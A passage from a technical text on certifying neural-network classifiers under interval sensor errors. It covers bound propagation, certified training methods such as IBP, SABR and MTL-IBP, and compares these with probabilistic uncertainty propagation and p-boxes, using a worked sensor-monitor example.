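The number of uncertain features is the best guide to whether splitting will help. On the collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs, a competition program called Agate used IBP with input splitting and proved 85 of the 139 true properties. SuperSimple, which runs CROWN without splitting, proved 54. But on the CORA benchmark, which has hundreds or thousands of inputs, SuperSimple proved 21 properties, nearly as many as the winner's 25.

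A reasonable order for an engineer is:

1. Bound the margins with IBP, and stop if this certifies a class.
2. Run CROWN on any margins that are still undecided. If several sensors share an error, give that error its own input.
3. Search for a point in the box where the network predicts another class. If there is one, the reading is ambiguous and tighter bounds cannot help.
4. If there are only about five uncertain features, split the input box and run CROWN on each piece. If there are many more, use a complete verifier that splits on neurons, and set a time limit.

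The monitor needs only the first two steps, because CROWN certifies A. If a reading is still undecided when the time limit expires, the engineer should treat every remaining candidate as possible.

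## Training a classifier so that its output intervals stay narrow

CROWN, complete verifiers and splitting the input box all leave the network's weights unchanged. An engineer who can still train the network can instead look for weights that give narrow intervals even with plain interval bound propagation (IBP). Ordinary training doesn't look for such weights, because its loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, depends only on the outputs at the exact readings. The usual remedy is to compute at least part of the loss from the output limits.

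### Training on the worst error in the box

Omae and colleagues did this in 1991 for a network with a single output, which should be 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If the output interval is [L, U] and the target is t, their loss is half the largest squared error in the interval:

(1 − L)²/2 if t = 1, and U²/2 if t = 0.

For an output interval of [0.7, 0.9] and a target of 1, the loss is 0.3²/2 = 0.045.

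To reduce the loss, training needs its slope with respect to each weight. The chain rule gives this slope as it does for an ordinary network, except that limits replace exact values. For a target of 1 and a weight w between a hidden neuron and the output, the slope is

−(1 − L) · L(1 − L) · h.

Here L(1 − L) is the slope of the network's S-shaped activation function, and h is the hidden neuron's lower limit if w is positive and its upper limit if w is negative, because those are the values that produce L. The same rule carries the calculation back to the first layer. Today's neural network software does this automatically when it differentiates the IBP calculation.

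In the six-box test described earlier, a network trained with this loss classified every box correctly, while one trained on the corners alone did not. Omae and colleagues point out that adding more points from inside each box might also work but could take an enormous amount of training. Using every combination of lower limit, midpoint and upper limit gives 3ⁿ points for n features, or about 3.5 billion points per reading for 20 sensors.

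They also tried a more general loss,

β × (worst-case error) + (1 − β) × (best-case error),

where β is between 0 and 1. On the six boxes, every value they tried above 0 gave a network that classified all the boxes correctly. With β = 0, the loss became very small but the network still failed, because the best-case error is small whenever one end of the output interval is close to the target.

In a second set of eight boxes, one box from each group covered some of the same points, so no network could classify both boxes correctly. Judging by plots of the decision boundary, Omae and colleagues found that β = 0.5 worked better on these data than β = 1, which uses only the worst case. This is probably because the shared points keep the worst-case error high whatever the network does, so a loss based only on the worst case falls little when the network classifies the rest of those two boxes correctly.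 Sensor data often overlap in this way near the boundary between two states.

### Worst-case logits

For networks with several classes, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case logits for each training example. The correct class gets its lower limit and every other class gets its upper limit. They then apply cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which for one example is

ln(1 + Σ e^−m),

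where the sum runs over the other classes and m is the correct class's margin over each. Raising any margin lowers the loss, so using the lower limits of the margins gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the box. Computing those limits directly from the last hidden layer makes the bound tighter, just as it does when certifying a decision.

The complete training loss is

κ × (loss at the reading) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss).

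The weight κ starts at 1 and falls during training, typically to 0.5. Meanwhile, the half-width ε rises from 0 to its target, and Gowal and colleagues found this gradual rise necessary. A network with random initial weights has extremely wide IBP intervals, which would otherwise obscure the information about the correct classes. They also found that training with a larger ε than the one used in testing could improve results on new images.

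Suppose A is the correct class for the monitor's reading. A's margins at the reading are 1.0 over B and 0.5 over C, which give a loss of 0.68. IBP's lower limits on these margins, 0.4 and −0.1, give a worst-case loss of 1.02. With κ = 0.5, the training loss is 0.85.

A small change to the weights shows how training can reduce this. Let a and c be the weights on temperature in h1 and h2, which are both 1 at present. While both ReLUs stay on, IBP's lower limit for A's margin over C is

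(0.8a + 0.4) − (1.2c − 0.4) − 0.5 = 0.8a − 1.2c + 0.3.

Raising a from 1 to 1.2 raises this limit from −0.1 to 0.06. A's margin over B doesn't depend on a, so IBP now certifies A.

However, the new weight also moves the boundary between classes. At 60 °C, the original network switches from C to A at 105 kPa, while the new one switches at 103 kPa. If C is the correct class at 104 kPa, the change has introduced an error. CROWN certified A with the original weights, so this reading alone doesn't justify retraining the monitor.

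Gowal and colleagues achieved the best results of their time. They reported verified error, which counts an image as an error unless a solver can prove that the network classifies it correctly for every permitted change to its pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

| Images | ε | Best earlier verified error | Verified error with IBP training, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 3.67% | 2.23% |
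| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 19.32% | 8.05% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8/255 | 78.22% | 67.96% |

The researchers used an exact solver because a network trained with one kind of bound is often easy to verify only with that kind. If the solver ran out of time and a simpler calculation also failed, they counted the image as an error, so the true error rates may be slightly lower.

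### Training on part of the box

IBP training produces networks that are easy to certify but less accurate on exact inputs. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) explain this by splitting the worst-case loss into one part that depends on the margins at the centre of the box and another that depends on the margins' half-widths. Much of the half-width is excess that no real input produces, but reducing it still lowers the network's accuracy.

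Networks trained with tighter bounds usually turn out worse than those trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to discontinuities, which make the loss harder to minimise. IBP's bounds are looser but change more smoothly as the weights change.

Adversarial training searches the box for the input with the highest loss and trains on that single point instead of propagating intervals through the network. The loss at that point is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the search may miss the true maximum. Networks trained this way are more accurate but hard to verify.

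Müller and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called SABR, short for "small adversarial bounding regions". For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Search the full box for an input with a high loss.
2. Multiply the box's half-widths by a number λ between 0 and 1 to get a smaller box.
3. Centre the smaller box on the input from step 1, then move it just far enough to fit inside the full box.
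4. Run IBP on the smaller box and use its worst-case loss.

Halving the input box often more than halves the output intervals. Affine layers scale every half-width by a fixed factor, but ReLUs can narrow intervals further. If a neuron's input is centred on −1, ReLU gives [0, 2] for a half-width of 3, [0, 0.5] for a half-width of 1.5, which is a quarter as wide, and exactly 0 for a half-width of 0.75. Müller and colleagues prove that, on average, ReLU output intervals grow more than proportionally with the input half-width when negative centres are more common than positive ones. They observed this pattern in trained networks.

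MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, is simpler still. It takes a weighted average of the other two losses:

(1 − α) × (adversarial loss) + α × (IBP loss).

For the monitor's reading, the loss is highest at 58 °C and 108 kPa, where A's margins are 0.8 over B and 0.3 over C. With λ = 0.5, SABR's smaller box runs from 58 to 60 °C and from 108 to 110 kPa.

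| Loss | Margin of A over B | Margin of A over C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at the reading | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Adversarial, at the worst point | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.78 |
| SABR, λ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.5 | – | – | 0.90 |
| IBP over the full box | 0.4 | −0.1 | 1.02 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.78. The SABR and MTL-IBP losses are both higher in this example, but neither is guaranteed to be, because SABR leaves out most of the box and MTL-IBP gives weight to a loss that may be too low. Later proofs remain valid, since training only selects the weights and the engineer still certifies each reading by computing sound bounds over its full box.

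De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if the loss increases continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as one parameter goes from 0 to 1. SABR and MTL-IBP both qualify. In their experiments, parameter settings that brought the loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily give a better network.

The best α also depends on how the engineer will verify the network afterwards. De Palma and colleagues recommend larger values for less precise verifiers. A monitor that must classify a reading every second and has time only for IBP needs a larger α than a system that can run a complete verifier for minutes on each decision.

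### What certified training costs in accuracy

The result of certified training is measured by clean accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly at their exact values, and certified accuracy, the share that it provably classifies correctly throughout the box. Raising one usually lowers the other, so comparing methods at a single setting can be misleading.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compared ranges of settings. They gave each method 300 trials per benchmark and kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures, which form a Pareto front. A complete verifier then had up to 1,000 seconds per image to determine the certified accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, for one setting from each method's front. CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden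 layers and CROWN for the final bounds.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 71.4% / 55.5% | 52.6% / 35.1% | 34.2% / 20.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% / 60.9% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| SABR | 82.0% / 64.1% | 56.1% / 34.3% | 42.1% / 27.4% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

The newer methods are clearly better when the changes to the pixels are small, with SABR generally giving the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. But for changes of up to 8/255, the older methods are about as good, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress has stalled. Gowal and colleagues' verified error of 67.96% corresponds to a certified accuracy of 32.0%, and eight years of work on IBP-based training have added only three or four percentage points to that.

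Some of the apparent progress in earlier papers came from poor tuning of the older methods. For example, IBP improved when more of the training was spent on the ordinary loss and when κ was changed gradually, a step later researchers had dropped. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better tuning of CROWN-IBP raised clean accuracy by nearly six percentage points over the best published results.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use to report accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues did this to make their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate validation images and got fronts that were almost always worse. An engineer should choose λ, α and κ on one set of readings and measure accuracy on another.

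The newest methods add a teacher, a second network with the same structure that has already been adversarially trained. De Palma trains the new network to reproduce the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's class probabilities, giving the new network an adversarial input and the teacher the original image. Both methods add IBP terms to make the new network verifiable.

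On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues report 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy for their method, and 81.6% and 64.6% for De Palma's method. Their teacher network had a clean accuracy of 88.7%, but a complete verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Making the network certifiable therefore lowered clean accuracy by more than nine percentage points. At 8/255, it lowered clean accuracy by almost twenty points, and certified accuracy reached only 35.8%. A network with a special structure instead of ReLUs reached 40.4% certified accuracy on that benchmark.

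It is hard to predict from these benchmarks how much accuracy a sensor classifier would lose. They perturb thousands of pixels at once, while the monitor has two uncertain inputs, and the distance between its classes may be much larger than the measurement errors. Finding out requires training the classifier with and without the interval loss and comparing both kinds of accuracy on the same readings.

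### Using measured half-widths

Published training code generally uses one ε for every input. Replacing it with a list of measured half-widths, one per feature, takes only a few changes. With r as that list, on the scale the network uses, a training step for Gowal and colleagues' loss becomes:

```
s = min(1, step / ramp_steps)
lower = x - s * r
upper = x + s * r
m = IBP lower limits of the correct class's margins
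worst = log(1 + sum(exp(-m)))
loss = k * ordinary_loss(x) + (1 - k) * worst
adjust the weights to reduce loss
```

For the monitor, r is (0.2, 0.1). The factor s increases both half-widths together, so halfway through the ramp they are 0.1 and 0.05. Each training record can have its own r, which is useful if the sensors differ in age or their accuracy depends on the reading. If preprocessing has made an interval lopsided, the program should store its two limits and move each one gradually outward from the reading.

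In SABR, the smaller box should also have half-widths λr, and its centre can move at most (1 − λ)r from the reading in each feature. The search for a bad input should take steps proportional to r, because a step that suits the thermometer could be too large for the pressure gauge.

Before training, it helps to check how many boxes from different classes overlap. Two boxes share a point if, for every feature, the readings differ by no more than the sum of the two half-widths. Suppose one training record is 60 °C and 110 kPa with class A, and another is 63 °C and 107 kPa with class C. The readings differ by 3 in each feature. With errors of ± 2 °C and ± 2 kPa, the half-widths add up to 4, so the boxes overlap and no network can be certified correct on both records.

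The share of records with such overlaps shows how much certified accuracy is unattainable with the current sensors, however the classifier is trained. If the share is large, better sensors will help more than a better loss function. A large share is also a reason to keep some weight on the ordinary loss, since Omae and colleagues' experiment suggests that training only on the worst case works poorly when the data overlap.

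Training with half-widths somewhat larger than the measured ones may help the network certify new readings. In operation, however, the input intervals must still use the measured half-widths. If the gauge's accuracy worsens from ± 2 to ± 3 kPa, the monitor must propagate an interval of ± 3 kPa for each new reading, even if it was trained with ± 2 kPa.

### Width penalties and calibration

Another way to get narrow intervals is to add their width to the loss as a penalty. Guel and Ceberio tested this in *Exploration of Interval Neural Networks for Handling Uncertainty* on a network with ordinary weights, trained to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits. They computed the loss at both limits of the output interval and trained on the midpoint of the two losses, the same idea as Omae and colleagues' loss with β = 0.5. Most versions also penalised wide intervals.

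The penalty captures differences in width that the midpoint misses. Losses of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same midpoint as two losses of 0.3, although the first pair comes from a much wider output interval. But a network can reduce the penalty in ways that don't help. Halving all the weights and constants in the monitor's last layer would halve the width of every logit interval, but it would also halve the margins. The lower limit of A's margin over C would go from −0.1 to −0.05, and A would still be uncertified. A network that gives the same output for every input has zero width and is useless as a classifier. Width therefore matters only relative to the margin, and a worst-case loss includes this comparison directly.

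Guel and Ceberio judge the resulting intervals by three kinds of calibration, meaning agreement between what the network reports and how often it is right. They call these midpoint, width-accuracy and coverage calibration. Their abstract doesn't define the terms, but natural definitions would be:

- **Midpoint:** of the images whose probability interval is centred on 70%, about 70% belong to the class.
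- **Width-accuracy:** the network makes more mistakes on images with wider intervals.
- **Coverage:** the intervals contain the correct value as often as they should.

Coverage is hard to define for a classifier. The correct value is 1 if an image belongs to a class and 0 if it doesn't, and an interval such as [0.36, 0.65] contains neither. One solution is to group many images with similar intervals and check whether the share that belongs to the class falls within those intervals.

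Output width would be useful for deciding which readings to send to a person if wider intervals reliably meant lower accuracy, but this isn't guaranteed. In Guel and Ceberio's experiment, every pixel has the same ε, so the output width varies only because the network is more sensitive around some images than others. With real instruments, the width also depends on the sensor. A poor gauge can produce a wide interval even when the reading is far from any decision boundary and the classification is still safe.

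The abstract doesn't state ε, the accuracy, the interval widths or which loss worked best. It reports that only some configurations produced intervals that were both informative and calibrated, which is not enough information to choose a loss.

Intervals can also be calibrated after training. *Trustworthy direct interval propagation via conformal prediction in neural network surrogates* (2026) applies conformal prediction, which uses examples kept out of training to adjust intervals until they reach a chosen level of coverage. Its networks predict physical quantities from interval inputs, and the adjusted intervals contained the true results much more reliably than the original ones. Coverage here is how often an interval contains the correct answer, which soundness does not measure.

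### Interval limits as ordinary inputs

A simpler design gives an ordinary network both limits of each interval as separate inputs. The monitor's network would have four inputs, 0.8, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and could learn from examples how to respond to wide intervals. But nothing guarantees that its output is right for every value between the limits.

The extra inputs are useful only if the half-widths vary. If the thermometer is always accurate to ± 2 °C, both limits are a fixed distance from the reading, so they contain no more information than the reading does. Training data from a mixture of good and poor sensors would provide this variation, but the network would still be unreliable for half-widths outside the range it had seen.

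Tomy George and colleagues used this design to locate a robot from distance and angle measurements. They expected the best results from describing each interval by its midpoint and half-width, as is usual in interval calculations, but using the two endpoints worked better. This surprised them because the two descriptions are equivalent. A neuron that multiplies the endpoints by a and b computes the same sum as one that multiplies the midpoint by a + b and the half-width by b − a.

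They attribute the difference to the random weights at the start of training. Weights with standard deviation σ on the endpoints correspond to weights with standard deviation √2·σ on the midpoint and half-width, so the two networks start with weights of different sizes. They then argue that smaller weights need fewer bits and so less computation. This argument is unconvincing, because the endpoint network starts with the larger weights when both networks are written in terms of the same inputs.

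The size of the training steps may be a better explanation. With plain gradient descent, the change in the midpoint's weight is the sum of the changes in a and b, twice what it would be if the network received the midpoint directly. The endpoint network's first layer therefore learns twice as fast at the same learning rate. If this is the cause, adjusting the learning rate or rescaling the inputs should remove most of the difference. The result also comes from a localisation task, so an engineer building a classifier should try both descriptions.

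Tomy George and colleagues also did better by training separate networks on parts of the calculation and combining them than by training one network on the whole. Each part is a simpler function, so its network has fewer weights to learn.

Training data can have interval targets as well as interval inputs. Sadeghi, De Angelis and Patelli (2019), in *Efficient Training of Interval Neural Networks for Imprecise Training Data*, train networks to predict intervals from such data. At each step, they minimise the largest error in the batch, a loss they chose for numerical stability. One badly wrong record can dominate this kind of loss, so the training data needs to be clean.

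### Interval weights

Some networks use intervals for weights as well as inputs. Ordinary deep networks have no built-in way to carry large input uncertainties through to the output, and *Interval Deep Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Safety Applications* (Betancourt and Muhanna, 2021) starts from this problem, as the monitor does. A companion paper, *Deep Interval Neural Network in Computational Mechanics* (2021), uses their network to infer material properties from sensor measurements, and adds that the network can represent uncertainty in its own parameters.

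Suppose each weight in the monitor's first layer could be anywhere within 0.1 of its present value, with the last layer unchanged. The product rule for intervals then gives these results:

| Uncertain quantities | h1 | h2 | Lower limit of A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | [1.2, 1.8] | [0.2, 0.8] | −0.1 |
| Weights only | [1.35, 1.65] | [0.35, 0.65] | 0.2 |
| Inputs and weights | [1.08, 1.98] | [0.06, 0.96] | −0.38 |

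If a network has interval weights, its output has some width even when the readings are exact, and more accurate sensors can't remove that width. An engineer should therefore run the network once with the input half-widths set to 0. Otherwise, they can't tell whether an ambiguous classification comes from the sensors or the model.

The weight intervals also differ in meaning from the input intervals. A calibration laboratory can check whether the true temperature lies within ± 2 °C of a thermometer's reading, but a weight has no comparable true value to check its interval against. The weight intervals come from the training procedure. The final bounds are therefore sound for every network whose weights lie in those intervals, but this doesn't guarantee that any of those networks is correct.

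Wang and colleagues use interval weights to represent model uncertainty. The probability limits from their classifier, CreINNs, define a credal set, the set of all probability distributions that fit within those limits. For the monitor, the limits of [0.36, 0.65] for A, [0.09, 0.33] for B and [0.17, 0.48] for C allow a distribution of 50%, 20% and 30%, in which A is the most likely class, but also one of 40%, 15% and 45%, in which C is the most likely.

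Using a set of possible weights can help when training data are scarce and the fitted weights are uncertain. However, uncertain weights widen the intervals at every layer, adding to the excess width that certified training is meant to remove. For a classifier that only needs to account for known sensor errors, ordinary weights and an interval loss address the problem more directly.

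## Comparing intervals with probabilistic uncertainty propagation

Interval methods check whether the predicted class could change anywhere in the input box. Probabilistic methods instead assign a distribution to the measurement errors and estimate how likely the class is to change. The two main ones are first-order variance propagation, which uses the network's derivatives, and Monte Carlo sampling, which runs the network on many random inputs.

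### First-order variance propagation

Metrologists usually start from a measurement model Y = f(X1, …, XN), which *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) describes as a function linking the quantity of interest to the quantities measured. For a classifier, f can be the margin of one class over another. JCGM's procedure then becomes:

1. Give each input a best estimate and a standard uncertainty.
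2. Run the network at the best estimates to get the margin.
3. Find the slope c of the margin with respect to each input. With several outputs, the table of slopes is called the Jacobian.
4. Combine the slopes and uncertainties using u² = Σ cᵢ²uᵢ² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢⱼ, where uᵢⱼ is the covariance of inputs i and j and the second sum counts each pair once. Independent errors have a covariance of 0.
5. Compare the margin with its standard uncertainty u.

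With rectangular errors, the monitor's inputs have standard uncertainties of 0.2/√3 ≈ 0.115 for x1 and 0.1/√3 ≈ 0.058 for x2. If the errors are also independent, the results are:

| Margin | Slope for x1 | Slope for x2 | Value at the reading | Standard uncertainty | Standard uncertainties above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | −2 | 1.0 | 0.258 | 3.9 |
| A over C | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.115 | 4.3 |

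If A's margin over C were normally distributed, C would score higher than A less than once in 100,000 readings. The true probability is zero, because the margin depends only on pressure, whose rectangular error never exceeds √3 standard uncertainties.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) leaves the same comparison undecided, but most of this difference comes from the slopes rather than from probability. Because the slopes describe the whole network, the temperature error cancels before step 4, as it does in CROWN.

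A program can also carry variances forward one layer at a time. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) gives the usual rules. An affine layer turns a covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, and an activation function multiplies each variance by the square of the function's slope. The covariance matrix for a layer of 1,000 neurons has a million entries, so *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) keeps only the variances and computes each output variance as ∑ⱼ Wᵢⱼ²vⱼ, as if the neurons were independent.

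This shortcut has its own dependency problem. It gives a standard uncertainty of 0.183 for both A's margin over C, where the correct value is 0.115, and A's logit, where the correct value is 0.231. Ignoring dependence can therefore make a standard uncertainty too large or too small, whereas it can only make an interval too wide.

### Where the slope misleads

JCGM's conditions for the first-order method require the function to have continuous slopes near the best estimate. ReLU does not meet this condition at zero. If the monitor's thermometer reads 55 °C, x1 − x2 is exactly 0 at the reading. A's margin over B is 2·h2. Most software sets the slope of ReLU at 0 to 0, so the method gives a margin of 0 with no uncertainty. Using the slope just above 0 instead gives a standard uncertainty of 0.258.

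For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and normally distributed inputs, exact formulas avoid this problem. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, use the following results for a neuron whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ:

mean of ReLU = σφ(μ/σ) + μΦ(μ/σ)

mean of ReLU² = μσφ(μ/σ) + (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ).

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. At 55 °C, with normal errors of the same standard uncertainty as before, μ = 0 and σ = 0.129. The margin of A over B then has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Thompson and McCrory add a formula for the covariance of two neurons, which completes the calculation for any margin. The formulas are only approximate for deeper networks, because the values entering the second hidden layer are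 no longer normal.

A simpler correction uses the average slope over the likely inputs, which is the idea behind the quasilinear approximation in *estimating uncertainty from feed forward network based sensing*. At 55 °C, the average slope of h2's ReLU is 0.5, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.13, fairly close to the exact 0.15.

Ordinary linearisation may still work well in large networks. Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, found excellent agreement with Monte Carlo sampling even for large input errors. They explain that the errors from individual neurons switching on or off tend to cancel in deep networks. Their network predicted functions instead of classes and used leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs instead of 0. The monitor has only two hidden neurons, so these errors won't necessarily cancel.

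### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling needs no slopes. Adapted to a classifier, JCGM's method is:

1. Choose the number of trials, M.
2. Draw M input points from the distribution of possible true values. For a rectangular distribution from a to b, each value is a + (b − a)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Run the network on every point.
4. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each margin, and sort the margins if a coverage interval is needed.
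5. Count how often the network predicts each class.

The function must be continuous, which is true of the logits of a ReLU network. A coverage interval also requires the outputs to have a continuous distribution, which a ReLU can prevent. At 55 °C, for example, A and B tie in about half the trials.

Every trial for the monitor's original reading gives class A, because the classifier outputs A throughout the box. But if all M trials give A, they show with 95% confidence only that the probability of another class is below about 3/M. For 1,000 trials, this bound is 0.3%.

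The error in an estimated mean is proportional to 1/√M, where M is the number of trials, so an extra decimal place takes 100 times as many trials. Thompson and McCrory checked this on a network with 12 hidden neurons that estimates the health of lithium-ion cells from two electrical measurements. They trained it on 124 samples and compared their exact formulas with sampling on another 40. Going from 1,000 to a million trials reduced the error in the mean by a factor of 32, which matches the 1/√M rule.

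Sampling is more informative when the class varies within the box. With the ± 6 kPa gauge considered earlier, the true pressure is between 104 and 116 kPa, and the network predicts C below 105 kPa. Interval methods can only narrow the answer to {A, C}, but sampling from a rectangular distribution also estimates the probability of C, which is 1/12, or about 8%.

This probability, the share of trials in which A scores highest, is different from A's average softmax score. With the original ± 2 kPa gauge, A scores highest at every point in the box, but its average softmax score there is about 50%, nearly the same as the 51% at the reading. The average mostly reflects how well the network separates the classes, while the share of trials shows whether measurement error could change the prediction.

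### Why the gap grows with the number of inputs

Diamzon and Venturi's formulas show how the two kinds of uncertainty grow. If every input has an independent rectangular error of up to ± β and the output has slopes q₁ to qₙ, then

standard uncertainty = β·√((q₁² + … + qₙ²)/3)

interval half-width = β·(|q₁| + … + |qₙ|).

The second line is the exact half-width for a linear function. If all n slopes have the same size, as in the earlier sum of n measured values, the half-width is √(3n) times the standard uncertainty:

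| Number of inputs | Half-width divided by standard uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 17 |
| 784 (a handwritten digit image) | 48 |

If an image's margin is 10 standard uncertainties above zero and the errors are independent, a change of class is practically impossible. But certifying the class requires a margin of more than 48 standard uncertainties, so a complete verifier would find a counterexample in which all 784 errors are close to their limits and push the margin down. Tighter bounds can't remove this difference, because it comes from considering the worst case. The required number of standard uncertainties is smaller when a few inputs have much larger effects than the rest.

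### Errors that do not average out

The case for using standard uncertainties in large networks depends heavily on independence. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ and all the slopes have the same sign, the ratio becomes

√(3n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

For 784 inputs, a correlation of 0.1 between input errors reduces the ratio of the interval's half-width to the standard uncertainty from 48 to 5.4. The true standard uncertainty is then 8.9 times the figure that assumes independence, so a margin that seemed to be 4.3 standard uncertainties above zero is less than half a standard uncertainty above zero. When the errors are fully shared, the ratio is √3 for any number of inputs.

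If the engineer knows the covariances, the covariance terms in the first-order formula correctly account for shared errors, including those that cancel because the slopes have opposite signs. A box of separate intervals can't represent this cancellation, but an engineer who doesn't know the covariances can still use it because it allows for every possible dependence.

Monte Carlo sampling has the same weakness as variance propagation if it draws each error independently. With 20 sensors, the chance that every error falls in the worst tenth of its range is 1 in 10²⁰, so sampling will almost never produce that case. The equipment will almost never produce it either if the errors are independent, but if all the sensors share a bad calibration, their errors can be near their worst values at the same time.

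A fixed calibration error also changes what the 8% chance of class C means, as it does for 95% coverage. If the ± 6 kPa gauge always reads 5.5 kPa too high, the true pressure is 104.5 kPa every time the gauge reads 110 kPa, and the network would predict C at that true pressure.

### Metrological frameworks for classifiers

The GUM was designed for quantities, but a class usually has no magnitude and therefore no standard deviation. Bilson and colleagues, at the UK's National Physical Laboratory, propose expressing the uncertainty of a classification as a probability for each class. Of the five sources of uncertainty they list, interval inputs cover only measurement error in new data.

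They also compare ways to reduce these probabilities to one number. Suppose two classifiers each give their top class 50%. The first gives five other classes 10% each, while the second gives one class 46% and four classes 1% each. Normalised entropy, which runs from 0 for certainty to 1 when all classes are equally likely, is 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second. Entropy is lower for the second classifier even though its top two classes are nearly tied, so it is a poor guide to whether a small measurement error could change the predicted class.

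Bilson and colleagues' first case study classifies land in a 20 × 20 km area of Scotland as forest, cropland, grassland or settlements. The inputs are satellite measurements in ten spectral bands, and the main source of error is imperfect knowledge of particles in the atmosphere. They used Monte Carlo sampling to produce 25 versions of the measurements for each of 189,142 pixels. They trained a Bayesian statistical model on 10% of the pixels from 2020 and tested it on the rest.

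The model misclassified 1.2% of the test pixels from 2020 but 5.7% of those from 2021, so modelling the input error didn't prevent a large loss of accuracy in a new year. Both error rates are probably too low, because the study included only pixels that had stayed in the same class for three years and that an earlier classifier had labelled with more than 95% probability.

The second case study is the heart-rhythm detector, which uses an optical sensor on the skin. A neural network trained on signals from 110 patients misclassified 20.9% of the signals from 24 others. Here Bilson and colleagues did not explicitly model input error, because the available approach needed too much computation to run on more than 100,000 signals. IBP would be fast enough, but each signal contains 800 readings, so the resulting intervals would probably be too wide to certify many classifications.

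Other researchers apply the GUM's formulas to the network itself. *Including Measurement Uncertainty to Improve the Reliability of Classification ANN* (Carratù, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) linearises a classification network to calculate the uncertainty of its output. *Input Data Measurement Uncertainty Propagation in Artificial Neural Networks* (Carratù, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) develops an analytical model of the network's internal behaviour that converts input uncertainty into prediction uncertainty. *Analytical Uncertainty Propagation in Neural Networks* (2025) does this using only the network's weights and constants, and applies the method to regression and image classification in the semiconductor industry. Like IBP, this method works on an already trained network.

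*Uncertainty Evaluation in classification-based ML measurements* (Angrisani, Arpaia and colleagues, 2026) takes the first steps towards a GUM-compliant procedure for classifiers, using battery health as a case study. It focuses on classes with a natural order, which the international vocabulary of metrology treats as quantities. In the experiments, the procedure covered all the relevant sources of variation along the measurement chain. The paper follows *Machine Learning Based Measurement Models* (2025), which applied the GUM to regression and used a resistance measurement to check the results against an established measurement model.

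Input error alone gives an incomplete uncertainty, because the relationship between inputs and outputs also depends on training. *Addressing Nonnegligible Model Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Assisted Measurements* (Angrisani, Cacciapuoti and colleagues, 2026) treats this model uncertainty as an additional component. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) includes it in first-order propagation by adding derivatives with respect to the weights to the Jacobian. These methods all estimate uncertainty without proving that the class stays the same throughout an input box.

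### Probability boxes

Engineers often know the distribution of one error but only the limits of another. A probability box, or p-box, can represent both. For every value x, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the true value is at most x. Calculations with p-boxes give the same answer as interval arithmetic when only the limits of the errors are known, and the same answer as ordinary probability theory when all the distributions and their dependence are known.

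Suppose the monitor's gauge has a calibration error of up to ±2 kPa with an unknown distribution, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 kPa. For a reading of 110 kPa, the true pressure has a normal distribution centred somewhere between 108 and 112 kPa. The probability that it is below 105 kPa, where C beats A, is highest when the centre is at 108 kPa, so it is at most 0.13%.

A plain interval can't give this result, because normally distributed noise has no limits. Assuming a rectangular distribution for the calibration error gives a probability of only 0.01%, but if a gauge always read 2 kPa too high, the probability would be about 14 times that at every such reading.

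Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, show how to carry p-boxes through a whole network:

1. Divide the range of each input into intervals, and give each interval a lower and an upper probability.
2. At an affine layer, take every combination of one interval per input. Use interval arithmetic to bound the outputs for each combination, and calculate its lowest and highest probability from what is known about the dependence between inputs.
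3. At an activation function, apply the function to the limits of each interval. For ReLU, merge the intervals that could produce an output of 0.
4. At the output, get the lower probability of a class winning from the intervals where it certainly wins, and the upper probability from those where it might win.

Like the union bound, step 2 doesn't require independence. The resulting probability bounds hold for every distribution that fits the inputs, which sampling can't guarantee.

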